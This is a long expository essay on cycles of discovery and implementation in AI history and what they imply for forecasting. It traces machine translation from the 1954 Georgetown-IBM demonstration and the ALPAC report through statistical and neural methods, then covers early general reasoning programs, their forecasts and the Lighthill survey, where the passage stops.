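# Cycles of discovery and implementation in the history of AI, and what they imply for forecasting

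## What discovery, implementation and "AI winter" mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things that otherwise take human thought, such as translating a text, recognising a face or planning a route. The field took its name in the mid-1950s from a summer research workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. People who write its history usually describe cycles in which a new method raises hopes and attracts money, then disappoints and loses its funding. In another account, common since about 2018, periods when researchers find new methods are followed by periods when engineers and companies put known methods to work. Both accounts appeal to forecasters because past cycles seem to offer a pattern to extrapolate, but their terms are loose enough that almost any decade can be made to fit.

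### Lee's two ages

The distinction between discovery and implementation in AI comes mainly from Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist, former president of Google China and founder of the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures. According to Fortune (2018), his book *AI Superpowers* argued that AI was moving from an "Age of Discovery", in which brilliant researchers have the advantage, to an "Age of Implementation", in which engineers need only be competent.

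Lee presents this as a general pattern. In *From Discovery to Implementation*, an interview with the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), he gave three examples: speech recognition, computer operating systems and the internet. Each began as a laboratory experiment that industry had not yet applied, and people then spent much longer fixing and adjusting it until ordinary users wanted it. He said the internet took "a good 20 years" to go from discovery to changing the world, and guessed that AI would take 10 to 20 years, or more, to reach every application.

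Speech recognition is an example of what he means. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, describes part of its history in *Between the Booms*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*. During the 1970s, a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek gave up writing down the rules of English and instead trained a statistical model on a large body of text. The group used the model's estimates of how likely each word was to follow another to guess which word a speaker had meant. By 1984 their system could reliably transcribe speech drawn from a vocabulary of five thousand words, though a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Later progress came mostly from cheaper processors, more memory and more text. At the end of the 1990s, Dragon NaturallySpeaking provided usable transcription on a home computer, and in 2011 Apple brought the same basic approach to the iPhone with Siri.

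In 2018 Lee applied the pattern to deep learning, the technique of training networks with many layers of simple connected units on large amounts of data. He wrote in *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018) that deep learning was the "only one true breakthrough in 60 years" of AI. It had lifted the field onto a plateau, he argued, which companies and governments were now exploring, much as an earlier generation had learned to apply electricity to lighting, cooking and trains. At a public event that October, Quartz reported, he called the headline successes in cancer diagnosis and the board game Go "mere applications" of that one discovery, and told the audience not to expect a renaissance with many more discoveries. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he said that once many practitioners know the algorithms, the discoverer loses the edge and success depends on speed,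 execution, capital and data. Lee thought China had the advantage in all four. His firm invested in companies that apply known AI, so he had a financial interest in the thesis.

He was less sure that discovery was over than the slogan suggests. In the WIPO interview he named three possible sources of another big breakthrough (brain science, quantum computing or other hardware, and language understanding) and gave each a 5 to 20 percent chance of making a big difference. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one makes a big difference is about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³) using the 5 percent figure and about 49 percent (1 − 0.80³) using the 20 percent figure. He set no deadline, so the forecast is hard to score, though the large language models of the following years provide a partial test.

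Lee's three examples are phases in the life of a single technology, but his claim about 2018 concerns a whole field, which can hold many technologies at different phases. One group may be tuning a ten-year-old method for hospitals while another finds the method that will replace it. Dividing the field's history into "ages" also requires a judgment about how large a breakthrough must be to count. To count only one in 60 years, Lee has to leave out a good deal, including IBM's statistical turn in speech recognition, his own field.

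The terms are safer when applied to methods. In this narrower sense, discovery means finding a method that does something earlier methods could not, and implementation means engineering, adapting and selling a known method until it does useful work outside the laboratory. Whether a whole field ever spends a decade mainly on one or the other is then an empirical question. The same caution applies to related schemes, such as the ages of research and of scaling proposed by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Scaling here means improving a known kind of model mainly by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model).

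### Four things that "progress" can mean

Someone who says AI progress stalled in a given year may mean that researchers stopped getting new results, that fewer working systems went into use, that funding fell sharply, or that the public lost interest. These are four separate trends, and they don't necessarily rise and fall together.

According to Haigh, combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from a peak in 1986 and bottomed out around 1999. Over nearly the same years, automatic speech transcription went from an overnight job on a mainframe to a product for the home computer. The fall in attendance therefore did not reflect the spread of AI software. Research continued too. In 1988, with attendance already falling, Judea Pearl of the University of California published the book on reasoning with probabilities that later helped him win the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

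Inconsistent labels add to the confusion. ARPA, the American military research agency, classed its 1970s speech recognition programme as AI, while IBM did not consider the work of Jelinek's group to be AI. In the 1980s companies used the term "expert system" for almost any program that applied hand-written rules to a complex process, and in the 1990s they sold the same basic idea as "business logic". A count of products sold as AI would show a collapse, but some of it would only reflect the change of name.

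### Four dates and a threshold

Delays can be compared across technologies using four dates: the year somebody published the idea, the year of the first convincing demonstration, the year someone first relied on the technology in sustained operation, and the year it reached wide use. A lag is the time between any two of these dates. Diffusion is the spread of a working technology among its possible users, which happens between the third date and the fourth.

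A convincing demonstration does not guarantee that a technology will soon be adopted. In *The Internet as Hyperbole*, a study of how fast communication technologies spread, Hannemyr recalls that Francis Ronalds showed the British naval authorities a working wire telegraph in 1816. The Navy could not see how it would replace semaphore between ship and shore. The telegraph caught on later in the century, when railways needed a way to stop trains colliding on single-track lines and Samuel Morse had perfected his code. Economists call conditions like these complements, meaning the other things a method needs before it is useful, such as data, cheap computing, skilled staff or a reorganised workplace.

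Wide use here means routine use by about a quarter of the people or firms a technology is meant for. The figure is a convention, and a fifth or a third would serve as well, but it has a precedent. *The Economy at Light Speed*, an essay by Cox and Alm for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, measured how long eleven inventions took to spread from their origin to a quarter of the American population. The essay also shows how much the choice of measure matters. For the telephone it counted households, for the car it divided vehicles by people aged 16 and over, and for the aeroplane it took miles flown per head as a share of the 1996 level. The choice matters even more with AI. A machine that reads cheques is in wide use when a quarter of banks rely on it, even if no household owns one.

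The choice of starting date can distort a measure of adoption time more than the choice of threshold. Hannemyr estimates that the internet had 79 million American users in 1999, a little over a quarter of the population, though this estimate runs high because it counts everyone in a connected household. He lists seven events that could reasonably count as the internet's beginning.

| Starting event | Year | Years to 1999 |
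|---|---|---|
| Invention of packet switching, the method of sending data in small blocks | 1964 | 35 |
| ARPAnet, the first network of this kind, begins operation | 1969 | 30 |
| Introduction of the Internet Protocol | 1983 | 16 |
| First commercial service providers | 1989 | 10 |
| World Wide Web and first browser | 1990 | 9 |
| Commercial providers form an exchange association | 1991 | 8 |
| Mosaic browser for home computers | 1993 | 6 |

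The internet took 35 years or six to spread, and both figures are correct because they count from different starting events. Packet switching is the published idea, and ARPAnet is a fair choice for the demonstration. Sustained operation is harder to date, since academics relied on the network well before households could buy a connection. Lee's "good 20 years" falls between the lag from 1969 and the lag from 1983, but he names no starting event, so readers can't tell whether it is right. The end point can also be uncertain. Cox and Alm gave the internet seven years from 1991, which would end in 1998, but the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published their essay in March 1997, so part of the seven years was a projection.

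Hannemyr was responding to a claim, widely repeated around 2000, that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 and the internet only four. The US Department of Commerce, which put the claim into circulation in 1998, counted the internet's years from 1993, when the network already had millions of users. The figures for radio and television came from an investment bank's graph that conflicted with every other count Hannemyr could find. He recounted the users, starting from the year each technology settled into its lasting public form (1920 for radio, 1945 for television and 1989 for the internet). By this count, all three passed 50 million American users in under ten years.

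A technology's lag also looks shorter when it is counted from the arrival of a complementary technology instead of from invention. Cox and Alm date the video recorder to 1952 and the microwave oven to 1953, which gives lags of 34 and 30 years. They then note that fewer than 1 percent of households had either when the microchip appeared in 1971, and that a quarter had both by 1986, "in just 15 years". This is a reasonable account of why the two products took off, but weak evidence that technologies now spread faster. A fair comparison would measure every technology between the same two milestones, and Cox and Alm still count from invention for the telephone and the car.

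### Booms and winters

A boom is a rapid rise in money and attention for AI, whether or not the underlying methods are new. It can come soon after a discovery or decades later, when a complement becomes available that makes an old method useful.

The phrase "AI winter" dates from 1984 and commonly means "a period of reduced funding and interest in artificial intelligence research", the definition on a reference page at EPFL, the Swiss technical university. This definition is too broad for counting winters, because research budgets dip often and every dip would qualify. A stricter definition requires funding, commercial interest and reputation to fall together for years, after AI has disappointed people who expected more of it. Hardly anyone disputes that there was a slump starting at the end of the 1980s, which Haigh reckons lasted two decades.

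Evidence on money comes from research grants, government contracts, venture investment and sales. Falling sales, failed companies and start-ups that can no longer find backers are signs of a commercial retreat. A subtler sign inside large firms is that managers stop attaching the word "AI" to their projects because it no longer helps them get resources. A boom shows the same signs in reverse. Universities react more slowly, so the survival of their AI courses is poor evidence against a winter. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers during the slump, although grants became harder to get and graduate students were affected.

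To measure reputation and general interest, Haigh suggests looking at student enrolment, the number of researchers, conference attendance and the volume of publications. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, another of his *Communications of the ACM* columns, he used two other measures to challenge a winter that other writers had inferred mainly from funding decisions: the membership of a professional society for AI and the frequency of the term "artificial intelligence" in a large collection of printed English. He also warns that the researchers at a few richly funded laboratories are the people who give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so lean years at those laboratories can be mistaken for lean years across the field.

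All of these measures are imperfect. Attendance depends on which meetings are counted, and by the early 2010s AI researchers had spread from two general conferences to about a dozen specialised ones. Both criticism and praise increase a field's mentions in print. Membership of an AI society may rise only because computing as a whole is growing, so Haigh compared his numbers with the parent body's membership. The case for a claimed winter is strong when the evidence from funding, companies and reputation agrees, and much weaker when it relies on one agency's budget.

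### Two forecasting questions

Forecasters use the history of AI to predict two things, which they often conflate. One is when a boom in progress or funding will end, or when a slow period will give way to a fast one. The other is how long a capability that already works will take to reach wide use.

The two questions can have quite different answers at the same time. In Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Dr. Kai-Fu Lee* (2018), the interviewer Byron Reese asked Lee whether, if all AI research stopped at once, it might still take 10 or 15 years to apply existing knowledge everywhere it could be applied. Lee agreed without reservation. Neither man offered data, but the reasoning holds whatever the number of years. Diffusion can continue for a decade or more after discovery stops, so a forecast of wide use in the 2030s does not have to assume further breakthroughs.

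The two questions are partly linked. Implementation costs money, so a funding collapse can slow it, and a new discovery can make a method obsolete before it has finished spreading. But they require different evidence. The natural tool for forecasting turning points is a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in comparable past cases, but AI has had very few winters, and at least one of them is disputed. Lags are easier to collect because every technology that reached wide use provides one, including those unrelated to AI. However, the length of a lag depends on the starting event. The internet's is either 35 years or six, so a forecaster who borrows such a figure has to start the clock for AI at the same kind of event.

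## Machine translation, 1954 to today

Machine translation means using a computer to turn text in one language into text in another. It makes a good first case because the task has stayed the same for seventy years while the method has changed twice. Researchers began by writing rules by hand, later estimated probabilities from existing translations, and now train neural networks. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, spread the idea with a memorandum in 1949. All the work was theoretical for the next five years.

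### Six rules and 250 words

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences on a keyboard and a machine printed English translations. IBM had built the system with Georgetown University, where the linguist Paul Garvin wrote the rules and Léon Dostert, a former wartime interpreter, led the project. The dictionary held 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately, and each item had at most two English equivalents. Six rules determined which equivalent to use and whether to swap neighbouring words.

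*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) traces how the rules handled one sentence. The Russian stem *ugl-* could mean "coal" or "angle", so a rule made the program check the ending. The ending *-a* selected "angle" and *-ya* selected "coal". Another rule then translated the ending as "of" and put it before the noun, which gave "magnitude of angle".

The 1954 demonstration used a little over 60 sentences, most of them about chemistry and built on a few patterns, such as "They obtain gasoline out of crude oil". None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. The rules could use only adjacent items, and the program did not analyze nouns, verbs or phrases. Hutchins concludes that the chemistry rules would have worked on further sentences of the same shape. The twenty or so sentences on other subjects impressed the journalists most, but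 the team had written dictionary entries to fit them.

Newspapers reported that the experiment was small, but they also reported Dostert's forecast that machines might well be translating in important fields of several languages "five, perhaps three, years hence". He thought about 100 rules would be enough for a vocabulary of 20,000 words.

Dostert wanted research money, and he got a grant in June 1956, after Soviet researchers had built a similar prototype. The grant officially came from the National Science Foundation, but the Central Intelligence Agency supplied the funds. After a few months' work, the enlarged Georgetown team abandoned the 1954 coding scheme. The demonstration had persuaded sponsors that computers could translate, but researchers could not extend its method.

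### The ALPAC report

By 1963 the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded machine translation research for most of a decade, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members were former machine translation researchers who had lost faith in the field. ALPAC's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), contains 34 pages of findings and twenty appendices.

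The committee first examined the demand for translation and found no shortage of translators. The government's main translation bureau, the Joint Publications Research Service, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Federal agencies together spent roughly $13 million a year on translation. The committee therefore saw little reason to mechanise the work unless machines could do it better, faster or more cheaply.

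To compare costs, it imagined an agency that needed 11 million words of Russian translated each year.

| Type of translation | Quality, in ALPAC's judgment | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Outside contractors | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine output, corrected by an editor | Fair | $400,000 |
| Machine output, uncorrected | Unsatisfactory | just over $80,000 |
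| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

Corrected machine output cost two-thirds more than the bureau's work for about the same quality. The machine figures came from a system the US Air Force was running at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, and they left out overheads. The figure for glossaries was a rough guess based on two European translation offices, and the committee offered all its estimates "with diffidence".

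Uncorrected output looked like a bargain, but it took about twice as long to read, and somebody had to pay for the readers' time. ALPAC worked out the saving per 1,000 Russian words, where N is the number of readers:

saving = $21.60 − $7.63 − N × $10 × (0.16 − 0.08) = $13.97 − $0.80 × N

The first two terms are the costs of human and machine translation. A reader's time costs $10 an hour, and the figures in brackets are the hours needed to read 1,000 words of machine and human translation. Machine translation is cheaper for up to 17 readers and more expensive for 18 or more. The committee noted that one agency sent about 90 percent of its translations to 175 people, and with that many readers machine translation would be far more expensive. But this counts everyone on a distribution list as a reader, and the committee suspected that many translations went unread.

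The psychologist John Carroll, another member, tested translation quality by mixing sentences from three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated the sentences for intelligibility on a nine-point scale. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could grasp the general idea "only after considerable study". In a reading test on physics texts, comprehension was 29 percent lower with raw machine output than with human translation, and 13 percent lower after an editor had corrected the machine output.

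ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, without expecting practical translation from it. It also recommended spending on better ways to evaluate, speed up and assist human translators. In a separate statement requested by the Academy's reviewers, Pierce suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics.

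Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that the quality was poor and that the results did not appear to justify the money, but he finds several faults in the committee's argument. The committee considered only the US government's needs and only translation from Russian. It printed output from four newer systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones read better, although IBM and Georgetown had built their system for those sentences. Two of the newer systems were still experimental. The committee also counted only unedited output as machine translation, which excluded the Air Force's system, even though that system was processing about 103,000 Russian words each working day in the summer of 1964.

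### Funding fell and use continued

Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a standard textbook as saying that the US government cancelled all its funding for translation projects after the report. Hutchins describes a more gradual decline. Several projects had already ended, including those at the universities of Washington and Michigan in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964, and Georgetown had received nothing after 1963. Others continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The federal government had supported 17 institutions between 1956 and 1965, and it was still paying for five projects in the autumn of 1970.

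The decline was still severe. In the 1996 article, Hutchins wrote that substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. His concise history of the field, *Machine Translation*, says most research funding ended for a decade. The 1996 article suggests a way to reconcile the two estimates, since it describes ten years of general neglect and a longer shortage of government money. The field's reputation also suffered, and for years researchers were almost ashamed to admit an interest in it. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, attributes the field's vulnerability to its reliance on a handful of sponsors. Whether this decline was part of a wider AI winter in the 1970s is disputed.

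One of the samples that ALPAC printed as evidence of failure came from a small company founded by Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962. Hutchins identifies the program that produced it as probably a forerunner of SYSTRAN, which became the most durable of the rule-based systems. The US Air Force began using SYSTRAN in 1969 for Russian scientific and technical texts, and by the mid-1980s it was translating 50,000 to 60,000 pages a year. The readers were engineers and scientists who knew their subjects well, had other sources to check against, and could put up with clumsy English.

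The European Commission, by contrast, had to work in several official languages. It began developing SYSTRAN for English to French in February 1976, according to *Systran Machine Translation at the EC Commission* (1983), and in March 1981 opened a pilot service with three language pairs for its translators in Luxembourg. Take-up was slow at first. The Commission ran 4,000 pages through the system in 1988 and 140,000 in 1994. The main growth in use there therefore came more than twenty years after the report that supposedly ended machine translation, and the method was older than the report.

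### Choosing the most probable sentence

The second method came from the IBM group that had turned speech recognition into a statistical problem. In the late 1980s the group extended the approach to translation. It treated a French sentence as an English one that a noisy channel had garbled into French, and the program searched for the most probable English original.

Given a French sentence f, the program chooses the English sentence e that maximises P(e) × P(f|e). The first factor, the language model, is the probability that someone would write e in English. The second, the translation model, is the probability that e would be translated into French as f. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, P(e|f) = P(e) × P(f|e) / P(f). P(f) is the same for every e, so it doesn't affect the choice.

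Take the French sentence *il a faim*, which is word for word "he has hunger". With invented probabilities, the calculation for three candidates looks like this:

| English candidate (e) | P(e), per million sentences | P(f given e) | Product, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| he has hunger | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| he is hungry | 40 | 0.3 | 12 |
| he is angry | 60 | 0.001 | 0.06 |

The translation model gives the literal version the highest probability, and the language model gives "he is angry" the highest because English writers use it most. Multiplying the two probabilities gives "he is hungry" the highest score. Neither model has to be very good, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses, and nobody has to write a rule about how French expresses hunger.

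The two models need different data. The language model needs only a large amount of English text, though even that was hard to find before the web. As Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM, IBM's speech group found its richest source in about 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases. The translation model needs the same text in two languages, so IBM used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in English and French.

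The text did not show which English word matched which French one, so the program had to estimate that too. It first treated every possible word pairing in two matching sentences as equally likely. Across many sentences, *maison* appeared opposite "house" more often than any other word, so the program raised the probability of that pairing and lowered those of competing pairings. It repeated the calculation with the new probabilities until they barely changed.

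Dictation software uses the same formula with a recording in place of the French sentence. It picks the words w that maximise P(w) × P(sound|w), so it can choose a likely phrase even when the speaker mumbles. Veterans of the speech groups at IBM and Carnegie Mellon University brought the approach to Dragon NaturallySpeaking, and Siri at first ran it on powerful machines in data centres instead of on the phone.

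Translation took longer to reach the public. Statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream language research by about 1992, but Google did not open its statistical translation service until 2006. By then programmers had moved from matching single words to matching short phrases, which handled idioms and local word order better. The European Commission adopted the phrase-based method in the early 2010s. It already had the kind of text the method needed, because it had begun collecting its human translators' work in a central database in 1995.

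### The neural turn

Phrase-based systems had separate parts for matching phrases, ordering them and judging the English output, and engineers had to balance these parts against one another. In 2014, two papers showed that a single neural network could do the whole job. Two years earlier, a striking result in image recognition had drawn many researchers to networks with many layers.

In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google used one network to convert a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second to generate the translation from that list, word by word. On a standard English-to-French test, their system scored 34.8 and a phrase-based system scored 33.3, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations.

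Encoding a long sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers tends to lose information. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this constraint in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Before writing each word, their network computed a weight for every word of the original and drew mostly on those with the highest weights. This mechanism, called attention, later became the core of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

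Google put a neural system into its public service in 2016, beginning with Chinese to English. That year, Yonghui Wu and colleagues reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that it cut translation errors by an average of 60 percent compared with the company's phrase-based system, meaning that it closed 60 percent of the gap between the old system and human translators. The figure came from people's ratings of human and machine translations of the same sentences, much as Carroll's had. It was a large gain, but Google ran the test itself and used simple sentences in isolation. Documents are harder to translate because a pronoun or a technical term may depend on something several paragraphs earlier.

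Better quality also changed ALPAC's cost comparison. If machine translation is free and takes 10 percent longer to read than a human translation, instead of twice as long, the break-even point rises from about 17 readers to 270, with the committee's other figures unchanged. For a text that only a few people will read, machine translation is then far cheaper, even counting the extra reading time.

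Use of machine translation at the European Commission has grown accordingly. The Commission's neural service, eTranslation, launched in 2017 and handled 19 million pages in its first year. According to the Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025), it translated 763.5 million pages in 2024, or about 2 million a day, and had almost 125,000 registered users outside the EU institutions. The Commission reports another record for 2025, with more than 890 million pages. Its translation department still produced about 2.5 million pages in the official languages that year. Presumably, nobody would have paid a person to translate most of what eTranslation handles, and the Commission still wants a human translator to be responsible for the wording of a law.

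General-purpose language models have since caught up with dedicated translation systems. In the 2024 round of the field's main annual evaluation, one such model came first in most language pairs. The organizers, Tom Kocmi and colleagues, subtitled their findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". Models have improved a good deal since then, so translation between major languages may now be solved, but translation for languages with little training text probably is not.

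### Three methods, four dates

The table gives the four dates for each method. Those for wide use are estimates.

| Method | Idea published | Convincing demonstration | First sustained use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 1949 | 1954 | 1964 | Probably never |
| Statistics | 1988 | 1990 | 2006 | Mid-2010s |
| Neural networks | 2014 | 2014 | 2016 | About 2018 |

1954 is a generous starting date for rule-based translation, because that year's demonstration convinced sponsors and journalists more than other researchers, who mostly dismissed it. The Air Force's system became fully operational in 1964. Rule-based translation later reached the public through free websites, but it probably never reached a quarter of the people who could have used it.

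The best evidence of how widely statistical translation was used is Google's 2016 statement that more than 500 million people used its translation service. That was about one in seven people online, and a larger share of those who regularly came across text they could not read. These users then moved to neural translation as Google switched its languages to the new method.

Rule-based translation took 15 years to go from published idea to sustained use, statistical translation took 18, and neural translation took only two. The choice of starting point affects these lags as much as it did for the internet. In 1949 Weaver suggested that a Russian text might be treated as English in code, which is close to IBM's idea. Counting from his memorandum, the lag for statistical translation is 57 years. Neural translation relied on a training method that became prominent in 1986, and its lag from that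 date is 30 years.

The switch from statistical to neural translation was much quicker than the one before it, mainly because what it needed was already in place. The statistical era had left behind huge collections of matched text and standard tests that researchers could use to tell within days whether a new system was better. Fast graphics chips were available to train the networks. Google already had a translation service with hundreds of millions of users, who didn't have to buy, install or learn anything to get the better translations.

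Replacing the method inside a working service is much faster than finding new users for that service. The Commission introduced neural translation in 2017, three years after the 2014 papers, but the yearly volume took another seven years to grow fortyfold. A forecaster who applies the two-year lag to some other technology should first check whether a comparable service already exists that could adopt it.

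## General reasoning programs and the disputed winter of the 1970s

Machine translation was aimed at a single task, but many of the researchers who gave AI its name wanted a program that could reason through any clearly stated problem. Between 1956 and the early 1970s they built several programs that did remarkable things on small problems. These programs inspired the field's most famous forecasts, and their failure to handle larger problems is part of the reason people say AI had a first winter from 1974 to 1980.

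### What the programs did

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon met at the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up to support the US Air Force, and designed the Logic Theorist there. Haigh recounts in *Communications of the ACM* that the programmer Clifford Shaw made it fit in the tiny memory of RAND's computer. In 1956 the program began proving theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic.

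The program worked backwards. To prove a statement B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. If it had no proof of A, it repeated the procedure on A, trying one route after another until a chain ended in something already proved. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

The same three men followed it with the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept the method of reasoning separate from the facts of each problem. GPS compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked up an action that reduces differences of that kind. Suppose a traveller in a London office wants to be in a Paris hotel. The difference is a long distance, which a train can reduce, but only from the station. Getting to the station becomes a smaller goal, which a taxi can meet. GPS solved logic exercises and puzzles in this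 way, but a person had to write the table that matched actions to differences for each new subject.

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) around 1970, conversed in English about a simulated table top with coloured blocks on it. When a user typed an order to pick up a big red block, the program identified the block, moved any others out of the way and picked it up. It queried impossible or ambiguous orders and answered questions about what it had done.

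### Why they did not grow

All three programs searched through sequences of moves, choosing from several possible moves at each step. If there are b choices at every step and a solution takes d steps, there are b^d sequences to check. Even three choices per step can soon make the search too long to be practical, as the table shows for an imaginary machine that checks 1,000 sequences a second.

| Steps to the solution | Sequences (3^d) | Time needed |
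|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | A quarter of a second |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1 minute |
| 15 | 14 million | 4 hours |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 40 days |
| 25 | 847 billion | 27 years |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 6,500 years |

Researchers call this exponential growth in possibilities the combinatorial explosion. Faster computers help little. With three options at each step, a machine 1,000 times faster can look only about six steps further in the same time (log 1,000 / log 3). So a program that impresses people on ten-step problems may be useless on thirty-step ones, and people can't tell this from the demonstration.

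A better remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for ignoring unpromising moves. If heuristics cut the average number of choices from 3 to 1.5, a twenty-step search shrinks from 3.5 billion sequences to about 3,300, and the imaginary machine finishes in three seconds instead of 40 days. But good heuristics usually depend on knowledge of the subject, so a rule that works for chess doesn't help with chemistry. During the 1970s, theorists also found that many of AI's standard problems were "NP-complete" or worse. Nobody knows a method for NP-complete problems that avoids explosive growth in the hardest cases.

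SHRDLU had a related difficulty. Winograd had given it every relevant fact about its blocks, and the facts were few enough that it could settle an ambiguous sentence by proving which reading made sense. In a larger world, somebody would have to write down far more facts, and the program would have to search through all of them. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Danny Hillis, who first visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, later recalled that the simple demonstrations "turned out to be just that".

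This case therefore has only two of the four dates. Newell and Simon published and demonstrated the idea in 1956, but no general reasoning program of this kind went into sustained operational use, let alone wide use. The work had useful by-products. The programming language Lisp, which John McCarthy of Stanford University created for AI research, was also used in physics and other fields, and AI researchers made some of the first proposals for time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Measuring the lag only on technologies that succeeded would leave this case out.

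### The forecasts

Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He traced many of the period's forecasts to their original sources, including most of those below.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines will be capable of any work a man can do | 1980 |
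| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines will set off an explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| 1970 | I. J. Good | A machine that far surpasses any person intellectually | 1984 to 2004 |

Good, a British mathematician and codebreaker, estimated in 1959 that it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", assuming it happened within a century. Between 1962 and 1970, his central date for machines that would transform science moved 16 years later, from 1978 to 1994. Simon's chess forecast came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion.

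Muehlhauser thinks that later writers exaggerate some of these forecasts. His first example is Simon's 1960 line about machines doing any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. But even in context, the technical forecast was about as bold as its reputation. Comparative advantage determines who does which job when both parties could do either, so people can keep it even if machines are better at everything. In other lines from 1960, which Haigh quotes, Simon expected machines to be technically able to replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years.

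The argument that early AI hype has been exaggerated is much stronger for a famous quotation from *Life* magazine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported that Minsky, the co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, had predicted a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot described in the article, said that Darrach had written about demonstrations he never saw. The article also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later claimed that he had shared McCarthy's view that success might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser could not find him endorsing that view before 1981. The quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky thought in 1970, although his 1967 forecast is genuine.

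A 1972 survey gives a broader picture of the field's expectations than a handful of quotations can, because most early AI papers contain no forecast and the optimists had more reason to publish one. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27 percent answered within 20 years, 32 percent between 20 and 50 years, and 42 percent more than 50 years. The first group was wrong, but nearly three-quarters of the respondents had put the date after 1992. The survey did not measure how confident they were.

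Some critics also voiced their doubts in public. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, that his picture of computing was out of date. Minsky then offered to bet that an existing IBM machine, properly programmed, could read print faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of AI that Muehlhauser, reading it fifty years later, found largely correct. Muehlhauser guesses that someone who had spent 40 hours studying the field in the late 1960s would probably have sided with the sceptics.

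McCarthy explained the bad forecasts in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. Every so often, he wrote, a researcher devises a general scheme that seems able to handle any problem once somebody supplies the facts. The creators of GPS believed this of their scheme, as did the creators of PLANNER, a later scheme that SHRDLU used. If they had been right, their published dates might have been reasonable. On this view, the forecasters' main mistake was overestimating their methods, which led them to the wrong dates.

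### What Lighthill argued

McCarthy was reviewing the most influential attack on AI of the period. In 1971 Brian Flowers, chairman of Britain's Science Research Council, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent survey of the field. The Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted it to buy them an expensive American computer. Lighthill finished his survey in 1972, and the Council published it with comments by four other scientists in what became the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

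Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a chemical. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and the mind. He thought both had achieved something, though less than people had hoped. Category B, which he called "building robots", included any program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, such as game-playing programs and SHRDLU. Its purpose was to link the other two categories, and he judged that it was failing.

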